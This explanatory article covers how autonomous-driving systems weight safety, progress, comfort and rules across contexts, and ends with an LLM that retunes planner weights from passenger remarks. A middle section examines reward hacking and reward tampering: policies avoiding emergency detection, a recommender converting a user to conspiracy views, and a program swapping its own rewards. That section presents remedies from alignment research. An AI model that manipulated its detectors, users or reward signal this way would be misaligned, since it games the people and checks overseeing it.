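# Changing the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort as driving conditions change

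## Objectives, weights and driving contexts

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Several times a second, the software chooses among actions such as holding the lane, slowing down or pulling out to pass a parked van. Engineers have it score each option on a few objectives, usually safety, progress towards the destination (also called efficiency), comfort and obedience to traffic rules. These objectives often conflict. Braking hard for a cyclist protects the cyclist but jolts the passengers, and a car that crosses a solid line to get round a broken-down truck breaks a rule to make progress.

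Engineers settle such conflicts with weights, numbers that set how much each objective counts against the others. In most published research systems, they choose the weights once, before the vehicle drives, so the same numbers apply on an empty road and with an ambulance behind. Human drivers seem to change their objectives with the circumstances, as Zhu and Zhao (2021) observed in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, where they described the usual fixed formula as a simplification. Researchers can study in their own systems whether a vehicle's weights should change too. Companies that run driverless vehicles on public roads do not publish their weights, so outsiders can only see how those vehicles behave.

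### From a score to a steering command

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network that turns what the vehicle observes into an action, by trial and error, mostly in a simulator. After every step, a formula called the reward function scores the action, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to higher total scores become more likely. The total includes later rewards, so a policy can learn to slow down now to avoid a crash three seconds later. The reward function's weights on safety, efficiency and comfort affect the network only during training. The trained network has no separate setting for comfort, so changing the trade-off means training again, unless the designers trained for many weightings from the start.

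Model predictive control (MPC) works without a trained policy. The planner uses a model of the vehicle to predict where different sequences of steering and acceleration would take it over the next few seconds, and searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. It carries out only the first step, then plans again from the new position. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a planner's cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so most mistakes in designing one are also mistakes in designing the other. They differ in practice because an MPC planner uses its weights afresh in every cycle, so an engineer or another program can change them between cycles.

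### The four objectives as formulas

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, collected the formulas that researchers use for each objective. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty x for a crash:

r_safety = −x if the vehicle collides, otherwise 0

This treats a scraped bumper and a pedestrian struck at speed alike. One variant multiplies x by the square of the speed plus 0.5, so that (in metres per second) an impact at 2 costs 4.5x and an impact at 10 costs 100.5x. Neither version distinguishes a near miss from a wide berth. For that, researchers use time to collision (TTC), the time left before two road users meet if both carry on as they are:

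r_safety = −1/TTC if TTC is below a chosen threshold, otherwise 0

If the threshold is, say, 3 seconds, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds and a penalty of 0.5. One second later, the gap is 10 metres and the penalty has doubled to 1.

Progress is the distance gained along the route, where d is the route distance still to go:

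r_progress = d(previous step) − d(now)

Saleem and Kim (2026) use this term, scaled and clipped to lie between −1 and 1, in *CORAL*, a reinforcement learning system for city driving. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead measures the distance gained along the lane centreline. Measuring along the route matters because, as Abouelazm and colleagues note, a reward for speed or raw distance also rewards a vehicle that is driving away from its destination.

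For comfort the typical quantity is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

r_comfort = −|a(now) − a(previous step)| / (time between steps)

A car that goes from coasting to braking at 4 metres per second squared in half a second has a jerk of 8 metres per second cubed. Nine of the reviewed papers left out comfort. Rule terms are mostly as simple as jerk, for instance a penalty for every kilometre per hour above the limit. None of the reviewed papers treated the speed limit as strict, so a large enough reward for progress can outweigh the penalty for speeding.

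The weighted sum turns the four scores into one:

r = w₁ r_safety + w₂ r_progress + w₃ r_comfort + w₄ r_rules

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), for example, uses weights of 20 for collisions, 5 for leaving the road, 1 for progress, and 0.1 each for harsh acceleration and jerk. Such weights mean little without the units of the terms they multiply. If the designers measured progress in centimetres instead of metres, they would have to divide its weight by 100 to get the same driving.

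Changing a weight can change which planned path scores higher in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula: five times the TTC score plus two times comfort plus five times progress, divided by twelve. Take two invented plans that both earn the full TTC score of 1. A brisk plan with progress 0.9 and comfort 0 scores 0.79, while a gentle plan with progress 0.6 and comfort 1 scores 0.83. If the weight on progress rises above about 6.7, the brisk plan scores higher. NAVSIM treats at-fault collisions and departures from the drivable area as multipliers that can bring the whole score to zero, so no amount of progress makes up for them. The benchmark's weights also affect how vehicles are trained, since researchers commonly use its score directly as the reward, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

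When a collision is just another term in a weighted sum, the total can favor crashing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a vehicle facing a stationary obstacle, which Abouelazm and colleagues repeat. Suppose the vehicle loses one point for each second it stands still and twenty points for a collision. The penalties are equal after twenty seconds, so a policy that expects a longer wait scores better by hitting the obstacle.

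### A changed score and a changed weight

When a pedestrian steps into the road, TTC drops, the safety penalty jumps and the vehicle brakes. The change is in r_safety, while its weight w₁ stays the same. Much sensible adaptation needs only this kind of change, with the weights left fixed. In CORAL, for example, a vehicle loses points for standing idle too long, but Saleem and Kim wrote an exception for red lights into the progress term itself. Abouelazm and colleagues propose a similar repair for progress terms that reward driving at the speed limit whatever the weather. They suggest calculating the target speed from traffic and weather as well as the speed limit.

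Changing a weight leaves the predicted outcomes the same but changes how they are traded off against each other. For example, a second of delay might now be treated as equivalent to less jerk than it was a minute ago.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) made a closely related distinction for robot arms in *Context Matters*. An arm can pass safely over a cold stove but not a hot one. They treat a person's preference for safety over speed as the same in both cases, with the heat changing only how much the distance to the stove matters. Their method therefore lets context change the distance score and keeps the trade-off between objectives fixed. In tests with simulated users, it needed a tenth as many questions about preferences to reach the same accuracy as methods that learned everything together. The evidence comes from tabletop tasks rather than driving, but it suggests that designers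 should consider whether a context belongs in the score before they change the weights.

An observer cannot tell from a car's behavior whether its safety weight or its safety score has changed, because doubling either one while the other stays fixed gives the same sum. A car that slows down after dark may have a night-time weight on safety, a risk formula that includes how far its cameras can see, or both.

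Weights can also change during training and stay fixed afterwards. Saleem and Kim trained CORAL in five stages, with progressively longer routes and tighter constraints, while shifting the emphasis from progress towards route following, safety, smoothness and rules. On the hardest stage, the finished policy reached its goal in all twenty test runs, against 5% and 10% for two comparison systems. Success fell to 55% when they removed both the staged tasks and the staged weights. This result concerns the order in which a network learns, because the weights depended on the training stage rather than road conditions. The finished policy cannot shift its priorities when night falls. "Adaptive" in a paper's title or abstract can mean that the weights change during training or while driving.

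### Which contexts, and whose emergency

The context is the set of features of the situation that are supposed to determine the weights. Darkness is the plainest example, though it does not affect all vehicles equally. Changes in light make cameras less reliable but have little effect on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and Saleem and Kim give this as a reason for using it. Removing the LiDAR input made no measurable difference in their own experiments, but their simulated streets had no moving obstacles to detect, so the experiments cannot show how much LiDAR helps. Still, a weight suited to night driving with one set of sensors may be needlessly cautious with another.

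Routine traffic also includes different contexts. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the balance of reward terms depends on the task, with merging and crossing junctions needing stronger safety terms and parking depending mostly on reaching the right position and angle. Knox and colleagues point out that values and driving customs also differ by region, and that designers could respond with many separate reward functions or a single one that takes the region as an input.

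"Emergency" covers two very different situations. One is the vehicle's own imminent crash. Zhu and Zhao list such "imminent events" as a separate driving task, in which the system learns to avoid a collision or make it less severe. As time to collision (TTC) falls towards zero, the safety penalty soon outweighs the jerk penalty, even with ordinary weights. Changing the weights may therefore make little difference, and there may be very little time to do it.

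The other kind of emergency is someone else's, such as an ambulance coming up from behind. A car that keeps to its lane at a steady legal speed can score well on safety, progress and comfort while it holds up a patient on the way to hospital. Those three formulas don't measure the delay, and the rule term accounts for it only if the designers included the duty to give way. The information therefore has to come from a context detector, which is the part of the system, or the person, that decides which context applies now. If the detector misses the siren, the car keeps its everyday priorities.

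### What the surveys found

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues also looked at how reinforcement learning papers combine separate objectives. The table shows how many papers they cite for each method.

| Method | Papers cited | Difficulty named in the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum, all terms equal | 13 | No priorities, so conflicts stay unresolved |
| Weighted sum with hand-tuned weights | 9 | Little guidance on the right balance; the best weights may depend on context |
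| Switching to a different reward under set conditions | 5 | Conditions multiply in real traffic |
| Weights learned from recorded expert driving | 2 | Heavy computation and a need for varied data |
| Lexicographic order, in which a lower objective counts only once the higher ones are tied or satisfied | 1 | No room for equally important objectives; hand-tuned thresholds |

The review concluded that none of the papers it covered had adjusted its reward function for context. Designers usually built a reward for one use, such as merging or city driving. A vehicle with several of these rewards would need a way to switch between them on the road, and the review stated that no such mechanism existed in autonomous driving. For future work, it proposed reward machines, which attach a different reward to each stage of a task, and rulebooks, which rank driving rules instead of weighting them.

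Taken literally, both conclusions are too strong. The five switching papers do tie the reward to features of the current state, which is a narrow kind of context. Li and colleagues also describe a 2020 overtaking system by Yu and colleagues that has separate rewards for leaving the lane, passing and returning. The review covers reinforcement learning, and its criticism on this point does not extend to planners that minimise a cost function, although Abouelazm and colleagues say that their criticisms do. Before 2024, researchers had already used recordings of human drivers to train networks that predict such planners' cost weights for the current situation. The conclusions seem right in the narrower sense that no paper in the review's sample had a general reward whose weights changed with the light, the weather or an emergency. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still cites the review for the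 complaint that adding everything into one number loses context, though it also mentions systems that adjust comfort or aggressiveness while driving.

The survey by Li and colleagues, revised in 2026, shows that the field has changed somewhat. Most reinforcement learning studies still use a weighted sum, and hand-set weights still transfer poorly between tasks. They report that better tuning often brings only small gains because the policy can still favour whichever term has the largest values. They see newer work moving towards adaptive rewards, including reward machines. However, the paper they cite for reward machines is a general one from 2022 and does not present a driving system, so it does not supply the mechanism that was missing in 2024.

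Another of their examples, *DriveMind* (2025), adapts the reward score to context. When a scene differs sharply from past experience, a model that handles both images and text describes the present hazard and the ideal outcome. The reward rises as the camera view gets closer to the ideal and falls as it gets closer to the hazard.

Some recent progress has come from reducing the number of weights instead of adapting them. CaRL, a 2025 system that Li and colleagues discuss, has far fewer weights to set because it mainly rewards completing the route, and handles violations by ending the run or multiplying the reward down. This also made training at large scale easier. Li and colleagues list as an open problem how to balance safety constraints and efficiency in a way that adapts as the vehicle drives and still guarantees safety.

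## Worked examples: when changing the weights helps and when it does not

Three invented examples show what changing the weights can and cannot do. The car picks the option with the lowest total cost. In all three examples, a second of delay adds 1 point to that cost and a collision adds 4,000.

### Braking, merging and making way

A car is following a van, and braking hard would lose 2 points in comfort. On a clear road, braking would cut the probability of a collision by 0.0001. At 4,000 points per collision, that is worth 0.4 points, less than the 2 lost, so the car holds its speed. When the van's brake lights come on, braking would cut the probability by 0.3, which is worth 1,200 points, so the car brakes. The change in probability is enough to change the decision with the same weights. An emergency weight ten times as high would make no difference behind the braking van, since the car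 would brake anyway. If that weight stayed on too long, the car would brake hard on a clear road, because the 0.0001 reduction would then be worth 4 points, more than the 2 lost in comfort.

Now the car is waiting to merge. Going at once saves 3 seconds, worth 3 points, and carries an estimated collision probability of 0.0005, a penalty of 2 points, so the car goes. At night the same gap is twice as risky, but the car's estimate is still 0.0005. The penalty should be 4 points and the car should wait, but it calculates a penalty of 2 and goes. If the designers double the safety weight after dark, the calculated penalty rises to 4 and the car waits.

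Doubling the weight compensates exactly for a bad risk estimate only if the estimate is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose darkness triples the risk from an unlit cyclist but doesn't change the risk from a well-lit lorry. Doubling is then too little for the cyclist and too much for the lorry. If engineers later correct the estimate but forget to undo the doubling, the car counts darkness twice. It scores the merge at 8 points instead of the correct 4, and refuses it even when it would save 5 seconds. Correcting the estimate is better where engineers can do it. Doubling the weight is a reasonable stopgap when they know that the estimates are too low at night but not by how much in each case.

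In the last example, an ambulance comes up behind the car on a road with a solid line. Crossing the line to let it pass adds 3 seconds and one rule violation. At 1 point per second and 10 points per violation, the penalty for crossing is 13 points. The penalty for staying in lane is 0, and both options are equally safe and comfortable. Crossing is therefore a dominated option, meaning it is no better on any listed objective and worse on two. Lowering the violation penalty to 0.1 points still leaves crossing with a penalty of 3.1. In general, if the penalty is w₂ per second and w₄ per violation, the total is 3w₂ + w₄ for crossing and 0 for staying, so no positive weights make crossing the better choice.

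The formula has no term for the ambulance. If the designers add a penalty of 1 point for each second the ambulance is delayed, and staying would delay it by 20 seconds, then staying carries 20 penalty points and crossing carries 13, so the car crosses. The new term can stay in the formula permanently because it is zero when no ambulance is there. Knox and colleagues list missing objectives among the warning signs of a badly designed reward, since leaving out an outcome gives it no weight. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing term explains why some driverless taxis have failed to yield to real ambulances.

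### When the trade-off itself changes

Changing a weight is the right fix when the predictions are sound, the list of objectives is complete, and people now want a different trade-off between those objectives. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger going to a drug store for either a snack or urgently needed medicine. They suggest letting passengers tell the car when arriving matters a great deal. If each second saved is worth 3 points to the passenger who needs medicine, the night merge gains 9 points against a true penalty of 4, so the car should go. On the same road, it should wait if the passenger wants a snack. This calculation can't be used to decide whether other drivers should face more risk because one passenger is in a hurry.

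Their other case is fuel, whose price changes often. Designers could change the weight on fuel use in proportion to the price. But if the objective is measured in dollars instead of litres, a price rise changes the score without any change to the weight. Knox and colleagues propose measuring all the objectives in money, which would replace the separate weights with prices such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020.

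### One fixed formula with the context inside

The same bookkeeping works for any context that the vehicle can observe. Write c for the context, s for the rest of the observed state and a for the action:

R(s, c, a) = w₁(c) r_safety(s, a) + w₂(c) r_progress(s, a) + w₃(c) r_comfort(s, a) + w₄(c) r_rules(s, a)

The weights vary with c, but R is a fixed function, so the same s, c and a always give the same value. In the merging example, the collision penalty becomes 4,000 × (1 + n) × p, where p is the estimated probability and n is 1 at night and 0 by day. Knox and colleagues suggested a single reward function for all regions that works the same way, and they add that a policy trained with it could generalise to regions it was not trained on.

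Weights that depend on an observed context c therefore still define a single fixed reward function, so standard reinforcement learning works without modification. The policy must receive c as an input, however. Otherwise its inputs don't explain why the rewards change, and it learns a compromise between the contexts. Separate weights are still useful in practice because engineers can check a short list of weights for each context more easily than one long formula full of exceptions.

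### Contexts that depend on the past

Sometimes the current observation does not reveal the context. Suppose a car crosses a solid line to make way for an ambulance. Once the ambulance is out of earshot, the car looks the same as one that drifted over the line by mistake. Designers might want to penalise only the car that drifted, and let the other return to its lane freely.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, handle such cases with a small machine that runs alongside the agent. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward function for each state. Their running example is a robot that delivers coffee on a grid of office rooms:

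1. The machine starts in state u₀, where reaching the office earns nothing.
2. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to state u₁.
3. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, it earns 1 and the task ends.
4. If the robot steps on a decoration in either state, the task ends with no reward.

Arriving at the office is worth 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier. If the policy receives the reward machine's state as an extra input, the reward again depends only on the present. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the environment and the reward machine together form an ordinary learning problem with one fixed reward function.

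An invented machine for the ambulance could have three states:

| State | What the reward counts | Event that moves the machine on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | The usual four objectives | A siren behind the car |
| Yielding | The usual four, plus the ambulance's delay | The ambulance passes |
| Returning | The usual four, with no penalty for crossing back | The car is in its lane again, which restores Routine |

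The machine can also speed up training. After each step, the algorithm can calculate what the same step would have earned in every other machine state, and learn from those results too. For example, a robot that wanders to the office without coffee still learns the way there. Similarly, a car might learn how to pull over for an ambulance while driving in ordinary traffic, which would help because ambulances are rare.

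Reward machines cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a place. They also need a detector to trigger each change of state. Abouelazm and colleagues list as drawbacks this reliance on transitions and the temptation to split driving into too many special cases.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a similar automaton for a vehicle, with states that lower the safety, progress or comfort reward. The comfort state, for example, responds to acceleration or turning above 80% of the maximum. Engineers can test the automaton with a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behavior for violations of a stated property. One such property is that the automaton enters the right state when the car drives too harshly. This partly provides the mechanism that Abouelazm's review found missing, but the states respond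 to how the car is driving, not to light, weather or sirens.

### Hidden contexts and the switching threshold

Often the car has only evidence about the context. A faint siren may come from an ambulance behind or from a street two blocks away. Let p be the probability of an emergency given the evidence. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each measured against the right choice for that situation. Switching to the emergency weights then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and keeping the routine weights has an expected cost of pM. The car should switch when

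(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F/(F + M)

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, the threshold is 1%. A car that follows the rule will switch weights when there is a 2% chance that the switch is needed. It will be wrong 98 times out of 100, but its average penalty will still be lower than if it hadn't switched. In the ambulance example, F is 13, the penalty for crossing the line unnecessarily. M is 7, because when crossing is needed, the penalty is 20 for staying and 13 for crossing. The threshold is therefore 13/(13 + 7), or 65%.

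When an emergency is rare, even a low probability threshold is hard to reach. Suppose an ambulance is behind the car at one in every 10,000 checks, and the detector detects 99% of ambulances and raises a false alarm at 1% of the other checks. Most people would call this detector 99% accurate, but after an alarm the probability of an ambulance is 0.000099/(0.000099 + 0.009999), or about 0.98%, which is just below a 1% threshold.

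The rule also assumes that the car must choose between two options immediately. In the ambulance example with p at 50%, staying has an expected penalty of 10 points and crossing has one of 13. If the car could instead slow down and listen for two seconds, it would then know whether there was an ambulance. Listening would add 1 point and delay any real ambulance by 2 seconds, so the expected penalty would be 1 + 0.5 × (13 + 2) = 8.5, lower than for either immediate choice. F and M also vary with the situation, since a needless stop is much worse on a motorway than beside a kerb.

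### The incentive to avoid or seek a context

A car's own actions can affect which context applies, or which context its detector reports. Suppose each step scores −0.1 in the routine context and −1 in the emergency context. Twenty steps total −2 in the routine context and −20 in the emergency context, so a policy gains 18 points by not triggering the switch. This can happen without any intent, because reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that raises the total, which could include staying beside a noisy lorry where the microphones miss sirens. If the emergency context instead waived penalties, so that each step scored 0, the policy would gain 2 points by triggering it.

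The incentive does no harm when the car cannot affect the context, as with nightfall. It can help when the context is the car's own imminent crash, because the policy is rewarded for driving in a way that keeps a crash from becoming imminent. It is dangerous when the policy can change the detector's report without changing the actual context.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for software that can change its users' preferences. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy content to a man named Bob. At first Bob rates seeing it at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100. Over two steps, showing the content totals 0 and leaving Bob alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the highest-scoring policy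 is to convert Bob. These totals score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, just as a car with switching weights scores each step by the current context.

They also proved a general result for a simple class of problems with two reward functions and a one-way switch that the agent controls. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the switch.

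Including the context in the state does not remove the incentive to avoid the emergency context. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once designers have chosen how to score a whole sequence of events, they can always rewrite the problem with one fixed reward function by including the history in the state. They can do this even if they chose the scoring badly. The reward of −0.1 or −1 per step is already a fixed function of the observed context, and the policy that maximizes it still avoids the emergency context.

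"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of choosing which preferences should count, such as the initial ones, the final ones or those in force at each moment. Every one either left incentives for unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. Driving seems easier because the presence of an ambulance behind the car is a matter of fact, unlike the choice between a person's earlier and later preferences, and designers can decide in advance how much the ambulance's delay matters. But the same problem arises if the car learns comfort weights from its riders, because it could raise its score by getting them used to rough driving.

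### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is a shorter horizon. A policy trained to look one step ahead cannot account for the 18 points, but it also cannot account for a crash three seconds away. Carroll and colleagues add that short horizons can create incentives of their own. For example, clickbait raises a recommender's immediate reward but later reduces the user's trust in it.

Designers could also give the policy 18 points whenever the switch happens, to cancel the loss. This works if every emergency lasts 20 steps. But if an emergency lasts 10 steps, the loss is only 9 points, so a policy that sets off 10-step alarms would gain 9 points each time.

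*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses agents that judge all future outcomes by the present reward function. Such an agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θ is the weights and k is the present step. While the routine weights apply, it values the next 20 steps at −2 in total whether or not the switch occurs, so the gain of 18 disappears.

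The result depends on whether the agent also predicts that different weights will govern its later actions. If it does, and the routine weights put no penalty on the ambulance's delay, it scores crossing the line as a loss of 13 points with no benefit, so it again has a reason to prevent the switch. An agent that does not predict the change, such as an MPC planner that scores its whole prediction with the present weights, has no reason to prevent the switch or to prepare for it, for example by leaving room to pull over.

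Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, base the reward on what would have happened under a default policy. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Its best policy is to give everybody a wristband. They change the reward so that it depends on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot then gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands, and serves only people it believes to be old enough.

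A car could apply its emergency weights whenever a vehicle driving normally in its place would have heard the siren. Designers would need a sensible default policy and a model good enough to work out what that vehicle would have heard. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the method does not suit cases where people want to control the agent through the actual event, as a remote operator would by pressing an emergency button.

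A stronger remedy is to use a context that the agent cannot influence. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a reward-learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift its expected result. They give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

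Preventing a shift in the expected result does not stop a program from manipulating its reward. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program is rewarded for a win by white or by black, and the program always plays the side the coin chose. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. The chance of each reward stays at one half, but after a swap the program is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose the stricter condition that the reward must depend only on facts about the environment.

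Designers who train in a simulator can come close to this, because the simulator records where the ambulance is. They can penalize the policy for delaying the ambulance even when the car's detector misses it, so the policy gains nothing by missing the siren. Basing a reward on information that the policy lacks is an established technique. Knox and colleagues describe a 2020 system whose reward used a target speed based on traffic-light and obstacle data available only during training. A planner on a real road has only its detector, so the planning method itself has to give it no incentive to miss the siren.

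### Published rewards that prefer a crash to staying parked

Each context with its own weights adds a reward function that designers can get wrong. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

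| Sanity check | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Does the reward give hints about how to drive instead of measuring outcomes? | 13 of 19 papers clearly did this |
| Does it rank trips differently from people? | 7 of the 9 rewards they could test ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 would have |
| Does it contain loopholes that a policy can learn? | None catastrophic; one racing policy kept to the middle of the track at the expense of better lines |
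| Are objectives missing? | No count; without a comfort term, a policy may drive harshly |
| Do objectives overlap? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repair costs can charge twice for the same damage |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of the 10 papers examined in detail |

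Abouelazm and colleagues adapted the calculation to include a stationary obstacle. The original compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Under the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress earns 1 point, so half of a 1-kilometre route earns 500. Reaching 60 kilometres per hour adds 3. The crash subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. The crashed trip scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0. Under a 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout, the crashed trip scores 601.5 and the parked car scores −50. That reward's collision penalty of 10 cancels only what the car earns in about a fifth of a second of normal driving.

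The two rewards that passed this test failed the one on risk. For a 2018 system that crosses junctions, a crash scores −10.1, staying put −1 and a successful crossing 0.8. Driving and staying put have the same expected score when the probability of success is 83.5%, or about one collision every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards makes the two options equal at about one collision per kilometre, which is still an estimated 2,000 times as many crashes as the drunk teenager would have.

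These sums assume speeds and route lengths, and they don't discount later rewards, although training in nearly all the papers did. One of the seven rewards under which crashing scored higher was for a racing game. The papers date from 2020 or earlier. Still, the gaps are so large that different assumptions probably wouldn't close them.

Designers may keep collision penalties low because a policy that crashes often early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a competent policy, or can gradually raise the collision weight to its proper value, much as CORAL's weights change between stages. That value should depend on the task rather than on the learner's current skill.

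The risk check works equally well on emergency weights. In the ambulance example, the penalty for crossing the line is 7 points lower than for staying, so the car would cross even if that added up to 7/4,000, or about 1 in 570, to the probability of a collision. If the designers want the car to yield more readily and raise the penalty for each second of the ambulance's delay from 1 point to 10, the penalty for crossing becomes 187 points lower than for staying. The car would then cross at an extra collision risk of up to about 1 in 21.

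## A ramp merge with weights set by a language model

Engineers can write separate weights for a handful of contexts, but they cannot foresee every junction or passenger request. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) instead uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to follow instructions in ordinary words. The model takes a description of the scene, or a remark such as "I'm feeling dizzy", and returns new weights for the planner. The paper tests the system only in simulation, on scenes from the nuPlan driving benchmark.

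### The planner and its costs

The planner uses a form of MPC called model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which searches by random sampling. Each cycle takes 100 milliseconds and has four steps:

1. The planner takes the plan left over from the previous cycle and makes many random variations of its steering and acceleration.
2. It predicts where each variation would take the car and adds up the cost.
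3. It averages the variations, giving cheaper ones a larger share.
4. The car carries out the first step of the averaged plan.

A variation with cost S gets a share proportional to exp(−(S − S_min)/β), where S_min is the lowest cost in the batch and β sets how strongly the average is weighted towards lower-cost variations. If β is 2, two variations costing 10 and 12 get shares of 73% and 27%.

The cost has terms for straying from the reference path, missing the target speed, steering angle, acceleration, steering rate and risk. The engineers' own weights, which they tuned by hand for smooth and safe driving, are 300 for the path, 2.2 for speed, 2 for steering angle, 0.5 for acceleration and 0.1 for steering rate. Risk has two parts:

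C_risk = w_soft × P + w_hard × (1 if P is above 0.05, otherwise 0)

P is the probability of hitting anyone, which the planner estimates from the predicted positions of other road users. If the chance of hitting one car is 2% and of hitting another is 3%, P is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.94%. That is just below the 5% threshold, so with the engineers' w_soft of 100, the path's risk penalty is 4.94 points. A path above the threshold also incurs w_hard, a very large penalty that the language model cannot change. The model therefore influences risk most when the planner is choosing among paths below 5%.

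### From a remark to a set of weights

The prompt, the text given to the language model, describes each cost term in plain words and includes some rules of thumb, such as raising the speed weight and lowering the acceleration penalty when the car needs to accelerate strongly. It also contains the current settings, a description of the scene and any request from the passenger. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, restates the aim, gives a whole number for each of the six adjustable weights, sets the target speed and describes the change in non-technical language.

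Martinez-Baselga and colleagues chose whole numbers because language models handle them more reliably than decimals. They define the scale as 1 to 10, although the prompt they print allows 0, which for risk would remove the adjustable penalty altogether. A formula turns each number λᵢ into a weight:

wᵢ = ŵᵢ × λᵢ / λ̄

Here ŵᵢ is the engineers' own weight and λ̄ is the mean of the six numbers.

The new weights take effect only after the passenger agrees to the description. A passenger who objects can say why, and the model tries again with the objection added to the conversation. The result can depend on when the passenger speaks. One passenger asked the car to be "super fast" and then said to keep it safe because of the traffic. The target speed was 12 metres per second when the second remark came as an objection, before the first change had taken effect, and 15 when it came as a new request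 afterwards.

### What the rescaling does

Dividing by the mean keeps the costs in a range that suits the planner. If the model output 10 for everything, nothing would change, because each number would equal the mean. A weight can change even when its own number does not, because a change in another number shifts the mean.

For "I'm feeling dizzy", the model gave 5 for speed, 7 for acceleration, 7 for steering rate, 6 for steering angle, 5 for the path and 5 for risk. The mean is 5.83, so the risk weight becomes 100 × 5/5.83, or about 86. For "We are very late, please be quick", it gave 9, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 in the same order. The mean is 4.33, so the risk weight becomes about 115. The risk weight therefore falls for the dizzy passenger and rises for the one in a hurry, even though the model gave 5 for risk both times.

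This does not make the hurried car safer, because the choice between two plans depends on the ratios between the weights. The table gives the ratio of the risk weight to each of two other weights, scaled so that the engineers' ratio is 1. The last two rows are from the ramp merge.

| Instruction | Risk number | Mean of the six | Risk weight | Risk relative to speed | Risk relative to acceleration |
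| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 5 | 5.83 | 86 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| "We are very late, please be quick" | 5 | 4.33 | 115 | 0.56 | 2.50 |
| Cautious merge | 8 | 5.33 | 150 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| Assertive merge | 5 | 5.00 | 100 | 0.71 | 1.67 |

For the late passenger, the weight on risk relative to lost speed fell to a little over half its previous value. The model also doubled the target speed from 10 to 20 metres per second, which further increases the penalty for driving slowly. For the dizzy passenger, the weight on risk relative to acceleration fell by 29%, so the planner is less likely to brake hard to avoid a small risk. The confirmation step leaves out the numbers, so neither passenger would learn this from it. The late passenger's description included the assurance that the car would "still be cautious about safety".

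The requests had little effect on the driving. In a merge among cooperative traffic, average speed ranged from 3.14 to 3.53 metres per second across the eight requests, because the surrounding cars set the pace. The measurements do not support Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' claim that comfort requests lowered acceleration and steering rates. Average acceleration was higher after "I'm feeling dizzy" (0.25 metres per second squared) than after the passenger felt better and asked for normal driving (0.22), and so was the steering rate. "Be conservative" tied with "We are very late" for the highest average acceleration, at 0.28. The paper reports single figures with no measure of spread, so the differences may be due to chance.

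### The ramp merge

In a harder test, the car had to yield to a vehicle that would not make room, then join the main lane and speed up to match the traffic. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues wrote a description for each phase, and the language model produced a set of weights from each. The cautious description put safety ahead of progress and called for a clear gap before entering. The assertive description, written for a car that had already joined the lane, put quick acceleration first and included the sentence "No immediate collision risk is present."

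With the cautious weights throughout, the car kept a safe distance and merged, but was slow to regain speed. With the assertive weights throughout, it collided with the other vehicle before it finished merging. When the weights changed from cautious to assertive between the phases, the car yielded safely and then accelerated well.

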